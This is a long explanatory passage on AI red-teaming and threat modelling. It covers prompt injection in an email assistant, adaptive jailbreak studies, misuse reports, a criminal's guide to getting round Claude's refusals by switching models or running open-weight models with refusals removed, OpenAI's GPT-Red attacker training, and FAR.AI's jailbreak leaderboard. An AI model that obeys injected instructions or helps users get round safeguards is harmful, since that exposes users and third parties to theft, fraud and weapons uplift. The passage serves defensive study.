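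One example given for the ontology is an assistant that summarises email. The actor is a scammer, and the technique is to send an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant display a malicious link. The weakness is that language models often struggle to tell instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal the user's data or install malware. The actor can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, so the ontology covers more than attacks.

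Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the impact, even though it comes last in the ontology. A red team can choose a harm, such as a leak of patient records, and work backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. If the team starts with a favourite technique instead, it may only find a way to make a model misbehave that harms no one. *MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling threats to AI agents, also assesses the possible impacts first, then uses attack trees to judge how likely they are.

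Bullwinkel and colleagues choose which harms to test for by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't decode a disguised instruction doesn't need testing against that disguise. The same model poses far more risk when it summarises medical records than when it helps someone write stories. Narrowing the tests this way saves a lot of effort, but the team will still miss any harm that nobody anticipated, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that harms are often hard to anticipate.

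### Experts, bounties, intelligence and AI

All these methods depend on people having good ideas. Domain experts can suggest harms and shortcuts that engineers wouldn't think of. A payroll clerk, for instance, might point out that an attacker with access to the email assistant could skip the confidential messages and ask for a change to an employee's bank details. Experts can also remove branches that look dangerous but would fail in practice. They may be less helpful about the AI itself, so they need to work with someone who knows how models fail.

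Bug bounties bring in outsiders who don't share the builders' assumptions, and a successful entry is a working attack. But the rules influence what people look for. If a company pays only for universal jailbreaks, it will hear little about attacks that work on only one dangerous question. Some people who find a valuable attack will also prefer to use it or sell it elsewhere rather than report it.

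Threat intelligence, or information about what real attackers are doing, helps a team decide which branches to consider first. Google's AI red team uses reports from the company's threat analysts, along with ideas from staff who test for abusive content and from researchers at Google DeepMind. However, *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) says that real attacks on AI systems have so far been rare. The accounts that Anthropic banned don't make up for this shortage of examples, because their owners were mostly using AI to attack other computers.

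AI models can also suggest attacks. A team could give a model the email assistant's diagram and ask for a hundred more branches, then have it write variations on the promising ones. Many will be duplicates or won't work, but a program can try the ones with a clear success condition, such as the fake secret leaving the mailbox. Nobody can run that kind of check for a biological weapon, so an expert has to judge each suggestion. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, Google is working hard to use AI in its red teaming, partly because real attackers use AI too.

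### Should builders think like an attacker?

Google's red team begins each exercise by defining the attacker and the attacker's capabilities and goals, and then plans the steps. Fabian and Rosenblatt call an attacker mindset the most critical asset a red team has.

Shostack has argued for years that "think like an attacker" is bad advice for most engineers. In *Think Like An Attacker?* (2008), on the Shostack + Friends blog, he compares it to asking someone to think like a chef. Few people know how to plan a restaurant's menu or get a hundred dinners cooked in an hour, and most developers know as little about how attackers spend their days. He wants developers to start with their own software, which they do know.

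In *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (2016), Shostack also doubts that a developer can predict the thinking of a foreign hacking unit, since even intelligence agencies with budgets in the billions can misjudge a whole society. His example is President Obama's statement that tribal divisions in Libya were deeper than American analysts expected. Shostack still wants developers to pay attention to what attackers actually do. He recommends a framework, explained in Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, that starts by asking what the team is working on and what can go wrong.

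Microsoft asked the teams building each feature to model threats themselves. This got everyone thinking about security early, but it meant the company had to give them very specific instructions.

John Kelsey, a former security consultant, replied in the comments on the 2008 post that, in his experience, designers like their systems and look for reasons why an attack is impossible. He had often found serious problems by sitting with a designer and repeatedly asking why an attacker couldn't do something. The designer usually had all the information needed to find the attack but hadn't been looking for it. This still supports Shostack, because Kelsey's questions were about the system and didn't require a theory of any particular attacker. But it also suggests that a diagram isn't enough unless someone reviewing the design wants to break it.

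Shostack's approach works well for the email assistant, which has a definite set of inputs, tools and permissions. It works less well for a general-purpose model, because the developer doesn't know what people will connect it to. A diagram of the developer's servers might help prevent theft of the model, but it wouldn't show whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. For that, the diagram would need to cover the attacker's whole project, including equipment and people the developer will never see. In one operation, Microsoft's red team connected a language model to ordinary speech software to build an automated phone scammer. A diagram of the model alone would not have included the speech software or the victim.

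Shostack's advice on AI partly allows for this. He separates teams that train a model from those that run or call someone else's, and designed PHANTOM-B only for teams that call a model. A developer of a general-purpose model could still draw diagrams for its main uses, such as a coding tool. For misuse outside those products, it makes more sense to start from a harm, draw the steps an attacker would have to complete, and mark where the model could help.

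### Attacks nobody has made yet

Catalogues are of limited use for deciding whether to release a new model. They mostly record attacks that people have already made and reported, but the developer wants to know what people will do with a model they have never had. Strom and colleagues note that even in ordinary hacking, most discovered incidents never become public. MITRE added a tactic for destructive attacks to ATT&CK only in 2019, in response to the rise of ransomware and similar attacks.

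ATLAS goes somewhat further by including attacks that no criminal is known to have used. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of evidence: "feasible" for techniques that have worked in research, "demonstrated" for those that have worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" for those used by attackers in a real incident. A developer that kept only the "realized" techniques would have a list suited to defending today's products but would lose the entries most useful for thinking about the next model. However, even the "feasible" entries come from experiments on existing models.

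Before a release, a developer can update the costs in its existing attack trees to reflect what the new model can do. Suppose that researching an employee well enough to write a convincing email used to cost a criminal $300, and a stolen mailbox was worth $100 on average. Attacking ordinary employees this way would have lost money, so the catalogues would contain few examples. If the new model can do the research for $1, the attack becomes profitable against almost everyone in the company, and the developer can test for it before criminals try it.

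## Should a defence be built for the strongest attacker or for those seen in practice?

Suppose a company tries 100 known jailbreaks on its chatbot. The chatbot refuses 99 of them every time, but the last one always works. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, averages 1% across the list. But an attacker who knows which jailbreak works can use that one and succeed every time.

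How much a jailbreak matters depends on who is likely to find it. Some researchers want builders to assume the strongest possible attacker. Others reply that real attackers mostly use simple methods, and that builders who prepare for brilliant attackers may neglect the ones they already face.

### The worst-case rule

Researchers who plan for strong attackers judge a defence by the best attack that anyone could carry out within a stated budget:

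R(D, B) = the maximum of S(a, D) over all attacks a in A(B)

Here D is the defence and B is the attacker's budget, which can cover money, time, knowledge and number of attempts. A(B) is the set of attacks possible within that budget, and S(a, D) is the success rate of attack a against the defence. A lower R means a more robust defence.

No list of attacks contains everything in A(B), so the highest success rate in a test can be lower than R but never higher. The average over the list is usually lower still. A test can therefore prove that a defence is weak but not that it is strong.

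The rule is easiest to apply when the attacker's limits are precisely defined. Cryptographers define security against every attacker with a certain amount of computing power. Researchers who studied attacks on image classifiers often let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that work on language models almost never sets such a limit, because any text might be an attack. This makes it hard to compare defences or agree on what counts as a successful attack. For example, a model that repeats a harmful passage from the attacker's prompt has technically produced harmful text, but the attacker already had the passage.

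A model with a low average loss rate can also be weak at one particular task. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) set AI models to attack other AI models in 21 scenarios, each with its own forbidden outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.9% of its contests overall. But in further contests on the scenario that involved protecting a secret, Opus gave the secret away in 30 of 60, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 3 of 60. Gemini gave in to false claims of authority in 26 of 60 contests, and Opus never did. A company that needs a model to keep secrets should plan for the 50% loss rate rather than the average, because an attacker who wants the secret won't spend time on the other 20 scenarios.

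### Persistence and learning

The number of attempts is an important part of the attacker's budget because small chances add up, as they did for the filter that missed one request in 10,000. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Two developers could therefore report different attack success rates for the same defence, one giving 0.1% per attempt and the other 63% per campaign of 1,000 attempts.

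Real attempts aren't independent, so 63% could be too high or too low. The 0.1% success rate might come from one request in 1,000 that always works, in which case an attacker who wants something else could try 1,000 times and get nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than 63%, but the provider can also learn from the attempts and may close the account after the fiftieth.

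Jain and colleagues measured how learning affects an attacker's success. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could read what had happened in earlier ones, while the defending model started each round with no memory. Attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round, depending on the defending model. They had succeeded in 7.9% to 16.8% of contests by the fifteenth, and the rate was still rising when the researchers stopped.

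Repetition alone could explain much of that rise. Against Gemini, for example, the first-round success rate was 1%. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, not far below the observed 16.8%. A separate experiment gives better evidence that attackers learn. On three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but couldn't see the earlier ones won none. The sample is small, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance.

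Memory also helped the defence. In another experiment, attackers won 31 of 54 contests against a model with no record of earlier rounds and 17 of 54 against one that had it. An attacker can get around the model's memory by opening a new session for every attempt, so a provider has good reason to link sessions from the same person.

Attackers can also share what they learn. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks word for word on the same model, the attacks worked again in 67% of trials. Once somebody has found a working attack, the next person to use it has far more than a 0.1% chance of succeeding on the first attempt.

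In *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several turns, the success rate also rose with the number of turns for every type of attack plotted. One type reached about 80% within five turns against GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

### Twelve defences, tested again

A static attack is one that testers choose in advance and don't change. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response. Static tests take little effort to run and repeat, so they are useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. They are a poor guide to the worst case, partly because the builder may have trained the defence on similar attacks. Attacks collected on one model may also miss another model's weaknesses. When Jain and colleagues replayed attacks written for one model on other models, only 12% of trials succeeded.

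In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) gave clearer evidence that static tests can be misleading. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose and tuned an attack for each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence had stopped all but 2% of the attacks in a standard static test, but 96% of the adaptive attacks got through.

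They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences, and the participants got past every one. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario.

This is strong evidence that a near-zero score on a static test means very little, but weaker evidence about how often a defence would fail in practice. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they write that they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, regardless of how hard that was. Most criminals also have far fewer resources than five hundred people working on the same problem. But the participants had only limited information about the systems they were attacking, so some of them worked under fairly realistic conditions.

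Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. One defence that relied partly on a hidden test failed against 76% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know how it worked, and against 95% once the attacker did. Secrecy helped somewhat, but too little to rely on.

Nasr and colleagues write that filters, though weak, can still block unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks, and they recommend them as one limited part of a larger defence. If nearly all attackers are unsophisticated, filters could prevent most of the harm.

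### The case for ordinary attackers

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers had been preparing for the wrong attackers. Many academic attacks used gradients, which show how each small change to an input would shift a model's answer. Calculating them directly requires access to the model's weights. Real attackers, according to the paper, used simple tactics, so companies had given defences against the academic attacks a low priority.

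Apruzzese and colleagues looked for gradient-based attacks in a public database of AI incidents and found none. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system that customers were already using. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human analysts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found decades-old tricks.

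This evidence is incomplete because the analysts saw only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. They would have missed a really good attack, because the detector would have confidently classified the page as safe. In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to their own question about whether real attackers compute gradients.

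Their argument about cost has held up better. Researchers often measure the cost of an attack by the number of queries it sends to the model. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. The winner's attack cost less in queries, but a criminal paying for people's time might have preferred the third-place team's. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three of the papers gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

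Some researchers wanted builders to compare the costs of attacks and defences, since a real attacker will choose the cheapest method that works. They also saw value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. These defences would fail a worst-case test.

Some attacks in public collections were not crimes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mainly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. In some, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved anything a real attacker was likely to want.

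### What access do attackers have?

Researchers may also assume that attackers have more access than they do in practice. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry what an outsider could access, then compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

One common type of attack, called evasion, alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. In its white-box form, the attacker needs the model itself as well as a way to send it inputs, and only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both. Another 34.6% gave them enough access for the black-box form. The number of queries that respondents allowed also differed from what researchers had assumed:

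| Queries an outsider could send | Respondents | Black-box evasion attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Companies tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most of the attacks needed a number in between. Grosse and colleagues concluded that every type of attack they studied was possible in some real-world settings, but that researchers often assumed attackers could do more than they can in practice.

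The survey is more than three years old and fits today's chatbots badly. Grosse and colleagues left out people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. A public chatbot belongs near the "unlimited" row, since anyone can open an account and keep querying it. With an open-weight model, every attacker has the white-box access that was rare in the survey. In 2023, 48% of respondents were already adapting models that someone else had built. If the original model is public, an attacker can practise on it before attacking the company's version.

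More recent papers haven't settled the argument about gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion detectors, which outsiders usually can't query, but its evidence about real attackers comes from the older work. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker could run a similar search without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best. That is plausible, but the paper assumes it and doesn't show criminals doing it.

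For language models, the choice between defending against the strongest attacker and defending against those seen in practice matters less than it used to. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks unreliable and recommended methods that work directly with text, and people typing messages did better than their automated attack. The strongest attacker to plan for in 2022 was a mathematician with a copy of the model, but for a chatbot in 2025 it could be an inventive person with an ordinary account, and far more people fit that description.

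### Misuse in 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer evidence reported by developers and security firms supports Apruzzese and colleagues. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers who added AI to their existing methods, such as a scam network that wanted to be more efficient and make fewer errors. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title found that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

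Guru and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. 69% had used AI to develop tools, mostly malware, before an attack, while only 6.5% had used it to move through a victim's network after breaking in.

Attackers also ignore most of the openings available to them. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report from the security firm VulnCheck, counted 495 software flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That is equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in the same period, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Exploited flaws increased by 10% from the previous six months, while published flaws increased by 45%. AI helped to find 1,061 of the flaws in Garrity's data, and attackers exploited 14 of those, or 1.3%. Rapid7, another security firm, found that disclosures of serious flaws doubled in a year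 while the number of newly exploited ones stayed at about 40 a quarter.

These figures justify fixing some flaws before others, but they don't justify waiting until attackers exploit a flaw, because in 23% of Garrity's cases exploitation had begun by the day the flaw was published. Garrity also warns that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years later, so the 1.4% could rise. Jailbreaks also differ from most software flaws, because everyone who wants to misuse a popular chatbot can use the same jailbreak, while a flaw in an obscure plug-in is useful only against the few sites that run it.

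Other cases look much more like the attackers in a worst-case test. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an espionage group with apparent links to the Russian state that targeted more than 20 organisations. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it and checked again until nothing detected it. This group is an adaptive attacker in the strict sense, and a fixed list of known malware is much less useful against it. Defenders used to delay such groups each time they recognised a tool, but this group could avoid much of that delay by automating the repairs.

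An attacker's technical skill has also become a worse predictor of how dangerous they are. Anthropic reports that a lone hacktivist, several profit-seeking criminals and a state operator each ran campaigns against multiple victims that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Guru and colleagues gave each banned account a risk score and found that technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28, or about 8% of the variation). The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

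### Trim

A criminal known as Trim shows how quickly one person's skill can reach others. Maor (2026), writing for the security company Cato Networks in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, follows him on a Russian-language cybercrime forum. Trim posted a guide to getting past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus on 13 March 2026, though *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the date as 31 March. On 21 June he returned with a product that searches websites for weaknesses. It combines Claude with GLM-5, an open-weight model, and 14 conventional scanning tools. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners to help him make money from it.

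In his guide, Trim told readers where to buy a key to Claude for $4 on the grey market. If Claude refused a request, they could switch to one of several other models, or rent a server for $3 an hour and run a copy of GLM-5 with its refusals removed. None of this required stealing a model or finding a flaw in Anthropic's servers. Stronger safeguards on Claude would have been less convenient for Trim, and might have lowered the quality of his results, but he had already planned for them.

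Maor's account relies heavily on Trim's advertising, which is the source of the claims about how often his methods worked. Maor doesn't identify any victims of the product. It is reasonable to believe the product existed, but much less clear how well it worked or how many people used it.

Even so, the case is a problem for attacker profiles. A buyer with no AI skill and very little money would sit near the bottom of Zhang's scales, but would be using the work of someone who had spent months on jailbreaks. A builder who plans only for unskilled attackers has to consider what they can buy.

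Maor also stresses that Trim said he had adapted a leaked system prompt from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Maor thinks attackers who know the exact wording of the rules can work around each one. Anthropic doesn't consider disclosing system prompts a cybersecurity risk, and publishes them itself. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, since a prompt sent with every conversation is hard to keep secret.

### What threat reports miss

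A developer can report only the misuse it notices. Anthropic finds suspicious activity through its own detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. An attacker who evades all of these won't appear in its reports, so the reports probably undercount the most careful attackers. The reports also can't cover someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

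Selection can also distort the picture in the other direction. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September report are notable and novel rather than typical. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify. Someone who read only these reports might overestimate how sophisticated the average attacker is, while still underestimating the best ones.

Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI found that attackers may use different models at different stages. A request that looks harmless to one developer might supply a missing part of a plan that the attacker began on another company's model.

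Records of past misuse are least helpful for rare disasters. If a catastrophic attack happened once a year on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in three years (e^−3, assuming attacks happen independently and at a constant rate). Three years without an attack therefore can't rule out a rate close to one a year, which would be intolerable for an attack that could kill thousands of people. A builder can learn much more about phishing from three years of records, because there are thousands of cases to study.

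### The strongest attacker within a budget

Builders can combine the two approaches by planning for the best attacker with a particular budget. For the email assistant described earlier, the team might assume an outsider with $10,000, one month and 5,000 emails to send. It would then hire the most inventive testers it could find to look for the best attack within those limits. Observed attacks can help the team set the limits and decide which weaknesses to fix first.

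The potential harm should also influence how large a budget a developer assumes the attacker has. For ordinary fraud, it may be enough to make an attack cost more than it earns, because a criminal who loses money will probably stop. This doesn't work on someone who wants to kill people and doesn't care about profit. For biological weapons, a developer might therefore assume an attacker with a larger budget than any it has observed.

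Under Kerckhoffs's principle, builders should usually assume no limit on what the attacker knows about the safeguards. Assuming a limit on the number of attempts is reasonable if the provider can enforce it, which is difficult because an attacker may use other people's accounts. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating a modest computing requirement as protection. In their view, if a cluster of ordinary hardware can break a defence in 24 hours, the defence doesn't offer the kind of security cryptographers mean when they say an attack takes too much computation to be practical.

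Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks makes some assumptions about the attacker explicit. It scores a jailbreak on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. The scale separates skill at hacking from skill at using language models, so a jailbreak can be valuable to expert hackers and still require unusual skill to reproduce. A jailbreak gets no points for ease of discovery if it takes months of specialist work to find or if only a trusted researcher knows it, but it gets the maximum once it is public.

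The ratings change as other tools improve. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. If no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would be serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating. This makes sense for measuring what an attacker gains, but each rating should be dated.

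A budget also needs a date, because AI is making skilled work cheaper. Suppose testers estimate that finding a way past the email assistant's safeguards would take an expert 20 days and cost $20,000. An attacker with $10,000 can't afford that, so the assistant passes. If an AI agent can later do the same work for $500, the assistant fails, even though neither the assistant nor the attacker's budget has changed. In the notation of the worst-case rule, A(B) has grown for the same B.

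The team can repeat the test whenever better AI tools become available, and can make the defence stronger than the latest test requires to allow for improvements before the next one. It can also rely more on limits on attackers that AI does less to remove, such as the need for access to a laboratory or for an employee's approval before a message leaves the company. A lack of money or staff is likely to become a less reliable limit.

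Using AI as the attacker makes frequent tests affordable, but the choice of model affects the result. With three attacking models, Jain and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as with the best single model, although this took three times as many contests. They also caution that an attacking model may refuse to try some attacks. A criminal can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so a builder who tests only with models that refuse will underestimate what an attacker with the same budget can do.

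## How do red-teaming tools turn an attacker model into a test?

The team with the email assistant has now defined its attacker as an outsider with $10,000, one month and 5,000 emails to send. Red-teaming tools automate writing those emails and checking what the assistant did with each. They have four parts: a source of attacks, a connection to the system under test, a judge that decides whether each attack worked, and a report. All four contain assumptions about the attacker, sometimes as default settings that nobody on the team chose.

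### The parts of a tool

In garak, NVIDIA's scanner, "probes" produce the attacks, "generators" connect to the system under test, "detectors" check each response for a particular failure, and "evaluators" turn the results into a report. Other tools have similar parts with different names.

A red-teaming tool's assumptions about the attacker show most clearly in where its attacks come from. Garak, which CSET described as having a fixed set of attacks, now combines static, dynamic and adaptive probes. Its typical attacker is still someone who knows many published tricks and tries them on any model, whatever its purpose. Microsoft's PyRIT can simulate a more patient attacker. The tester states an objective, and a second AI model can pursue it over many messages, changing its approach after each refusal. Promptfoo, an open-source tool for application developers, starts from a description of what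 the application does and writes attacks to fit it. For a bank's chatbot, it might write messages from a customer trying to see someone else's balance. Inspect provides a test structure, made up of a dataset, a procedure for running the model and a scorer, and leaves the choice of attacker to the tester.

A tool's connection to its target determines what access the simulated attacker has. garak can test anything from a bare model to a full application with its filters and tools. Testing the bare model shows what an attacker could do after getting past the filters, while testing the application shows what a real user would face. For the email assistant, a tool that types attacks into the chat window simulates an employee. To simulate the outsider, it has to put the attacks in the mailbox and then ask the assistant an innocent question.

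Red-teaming tools often represent an attacker's persistence as a number in the settings. garak has one option for how many responses to collect for each prompt and another for the score at which a response counts as a failure. A team that leaves the number of responses at a low default is assuming an attacker who gives up quickly.

A few lines of code can check whether a fake secret has left a mailbox. For harms without such a clear test, most tools have another language model judge the result, and that model makes mistakes.

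Reports usually give an attack success rate for each type of attack. Unless the tester separates them, this rate counts a jailbreak that produces a rude poem the same as one that produces working malware. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for grading jailbreaks, with criteria much like those in Anthropic's draft scale, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026).

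### GPT-Red

All four tools depend on people, or on models not trained for the job, to come up with attacks. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to invent them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, and an OpenAI post with the same title (2026) gives the main results. The model mostly looks for prompt injections, a term that OpenAI, like Vassilev and colleagues, uses for both "direct" attacks by users and "indirect" ones by third parties.

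For indirect attacks, the threat model lets GPT-Red change one piece of material that the target reads, such as a search result, or a small number of unimportant files. It can't touch the user's own instructions to the model. Training then works as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defending model, a place to put the attack and a goal for the attacker, such as stealing (simulated) private data.
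2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises. Only the final version counts.
3. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, and GPT-Red earns nothing for them.
4. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. Training adjusts both models towards whatever earned rewards.

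In self-play, an attacker model and a defender model train against each other, so each side's improvement makes the other's job harder. The defender's reward has to include finishing its task, since it could otherwise resist every attack by ignoring all outside material. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack, but with several it learned to probe each model for its particular weaknesses.

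For jailbreaks, GPT-Red's reward depends on how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The checks reject attacks that already contain the harmful content, such as a request to translate it. Without this rule, GPT-Red could have earned rewards for getting back what the attacker already had, an empty success that Rando and colleagues warned about.

Wallace and colleagues describe the threat model as realistic. The limits on what GPT-Red can change mostly are realistic, but it has more information than a typical outside attacker would. It usually receives the user's latest message and, after a practice attack, often receives the defender's probability for each word. An attacker emailing a stranger would have neither, although they could practise on the same model through their own account. These advantages are reasonable in a tool for finding weaknesses, but they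 make its success rate a poor predictor of how often outsiders would succeed.

#### Against human red-teamers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public prompt injection competition, which differed from the scenarios GPT-Red was trained on. The target was GPT-5.1, by then an old model. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

Some of that gap comes from practice against the target. When Wallace and colleagues asked the ordinary GPT-5.5 for a single attack without letting it test anything, it did about as well as the humans. It did much better once it could try attacks on the defender and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. They note that this doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. The competition didn't test that ability because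 it had already fixed the scenarios and goals.

GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In another test, of ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

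#### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI kept GPT-Red internal and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol fails a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. It fails against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks overall. OpenAI also checked that the model hadn't become safer just by refusing more or doing less, and found its ordinary abilities unaffected.

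The 0.05% is the least informative of these numbers, because GPT-5.6 had trained against the same attacker. Wallace and colleagues ran harder tests by holding back from training several datasets, the whole area of agentic coding, and the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. Between about 11% and just under 50% of the attacks in these tests succeeded. On the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the competition, but those attacks were a fixed set written before GPT-5.6 existed.

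Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks that span several messages, and on jailbreaks for harmful content. The last gap matters most for the biological weapons case, because GPT-5.6's resistance to hidden instructions in an email is weak evidence about how it would respond to a persistent user who wants a pathogen. The success rates could also overstate the danger to real users, since the competition tests left out the protections OpenAI puts around its models.

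### FAR.AI's test of four models

A company's test of its own model also can't show how the model compares with competitors' models. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the results from June and July 2026.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them because companies tend to block widely shared prompts. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 combinations that a program chose at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together. The random set represents an attacker who has the tools but no judgement, and the red-teamer's set represents one who knows what tends to work.

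The test used 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions with little legitimate use, which outside experts had reviewed, and half stated a harmful aim more openly. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the test had three stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. Combinations that passed both stages were run on all 72, and those that worked on at least 75% of them in at least one domain counted as universal jailbreaks.

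| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000, if one exists |

Against Grok, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal. Against Gemini, the figures were 2% and 46%. Expertise made a large difference against these two weaker models, but none that the test could detect against the two stronger ones. The expert mostly found more jailbreaks in the domains where random search had already found some. Across the ten pairs of weaker model and domain, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could use random search alone to find its weak domains, but would badly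 underestimate how exposed they are.

In its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says the $58 attack on Grok extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". The technical results support a narrower claim. A jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count, and random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in every other domain.

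FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires developers to have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that stop known or easily discovered versions of these jailbreaks from reliably getting practical help in the five domains. The bar is deliberately low, requiring only defences that other developers already use. Timm and colleagues stress that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. Failing is more informative than passing, because it shows that an attacker can get help using methods that competitors have learned to block.

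### What it costs to find a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are simple averages. Timm and colleagues divided what they spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, which implies that they spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 63 successes may include many versions of the same idea. They therefore also worked out what it would cost an economical attacker to find the first one:

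Cost = c × n × (N / W) × r

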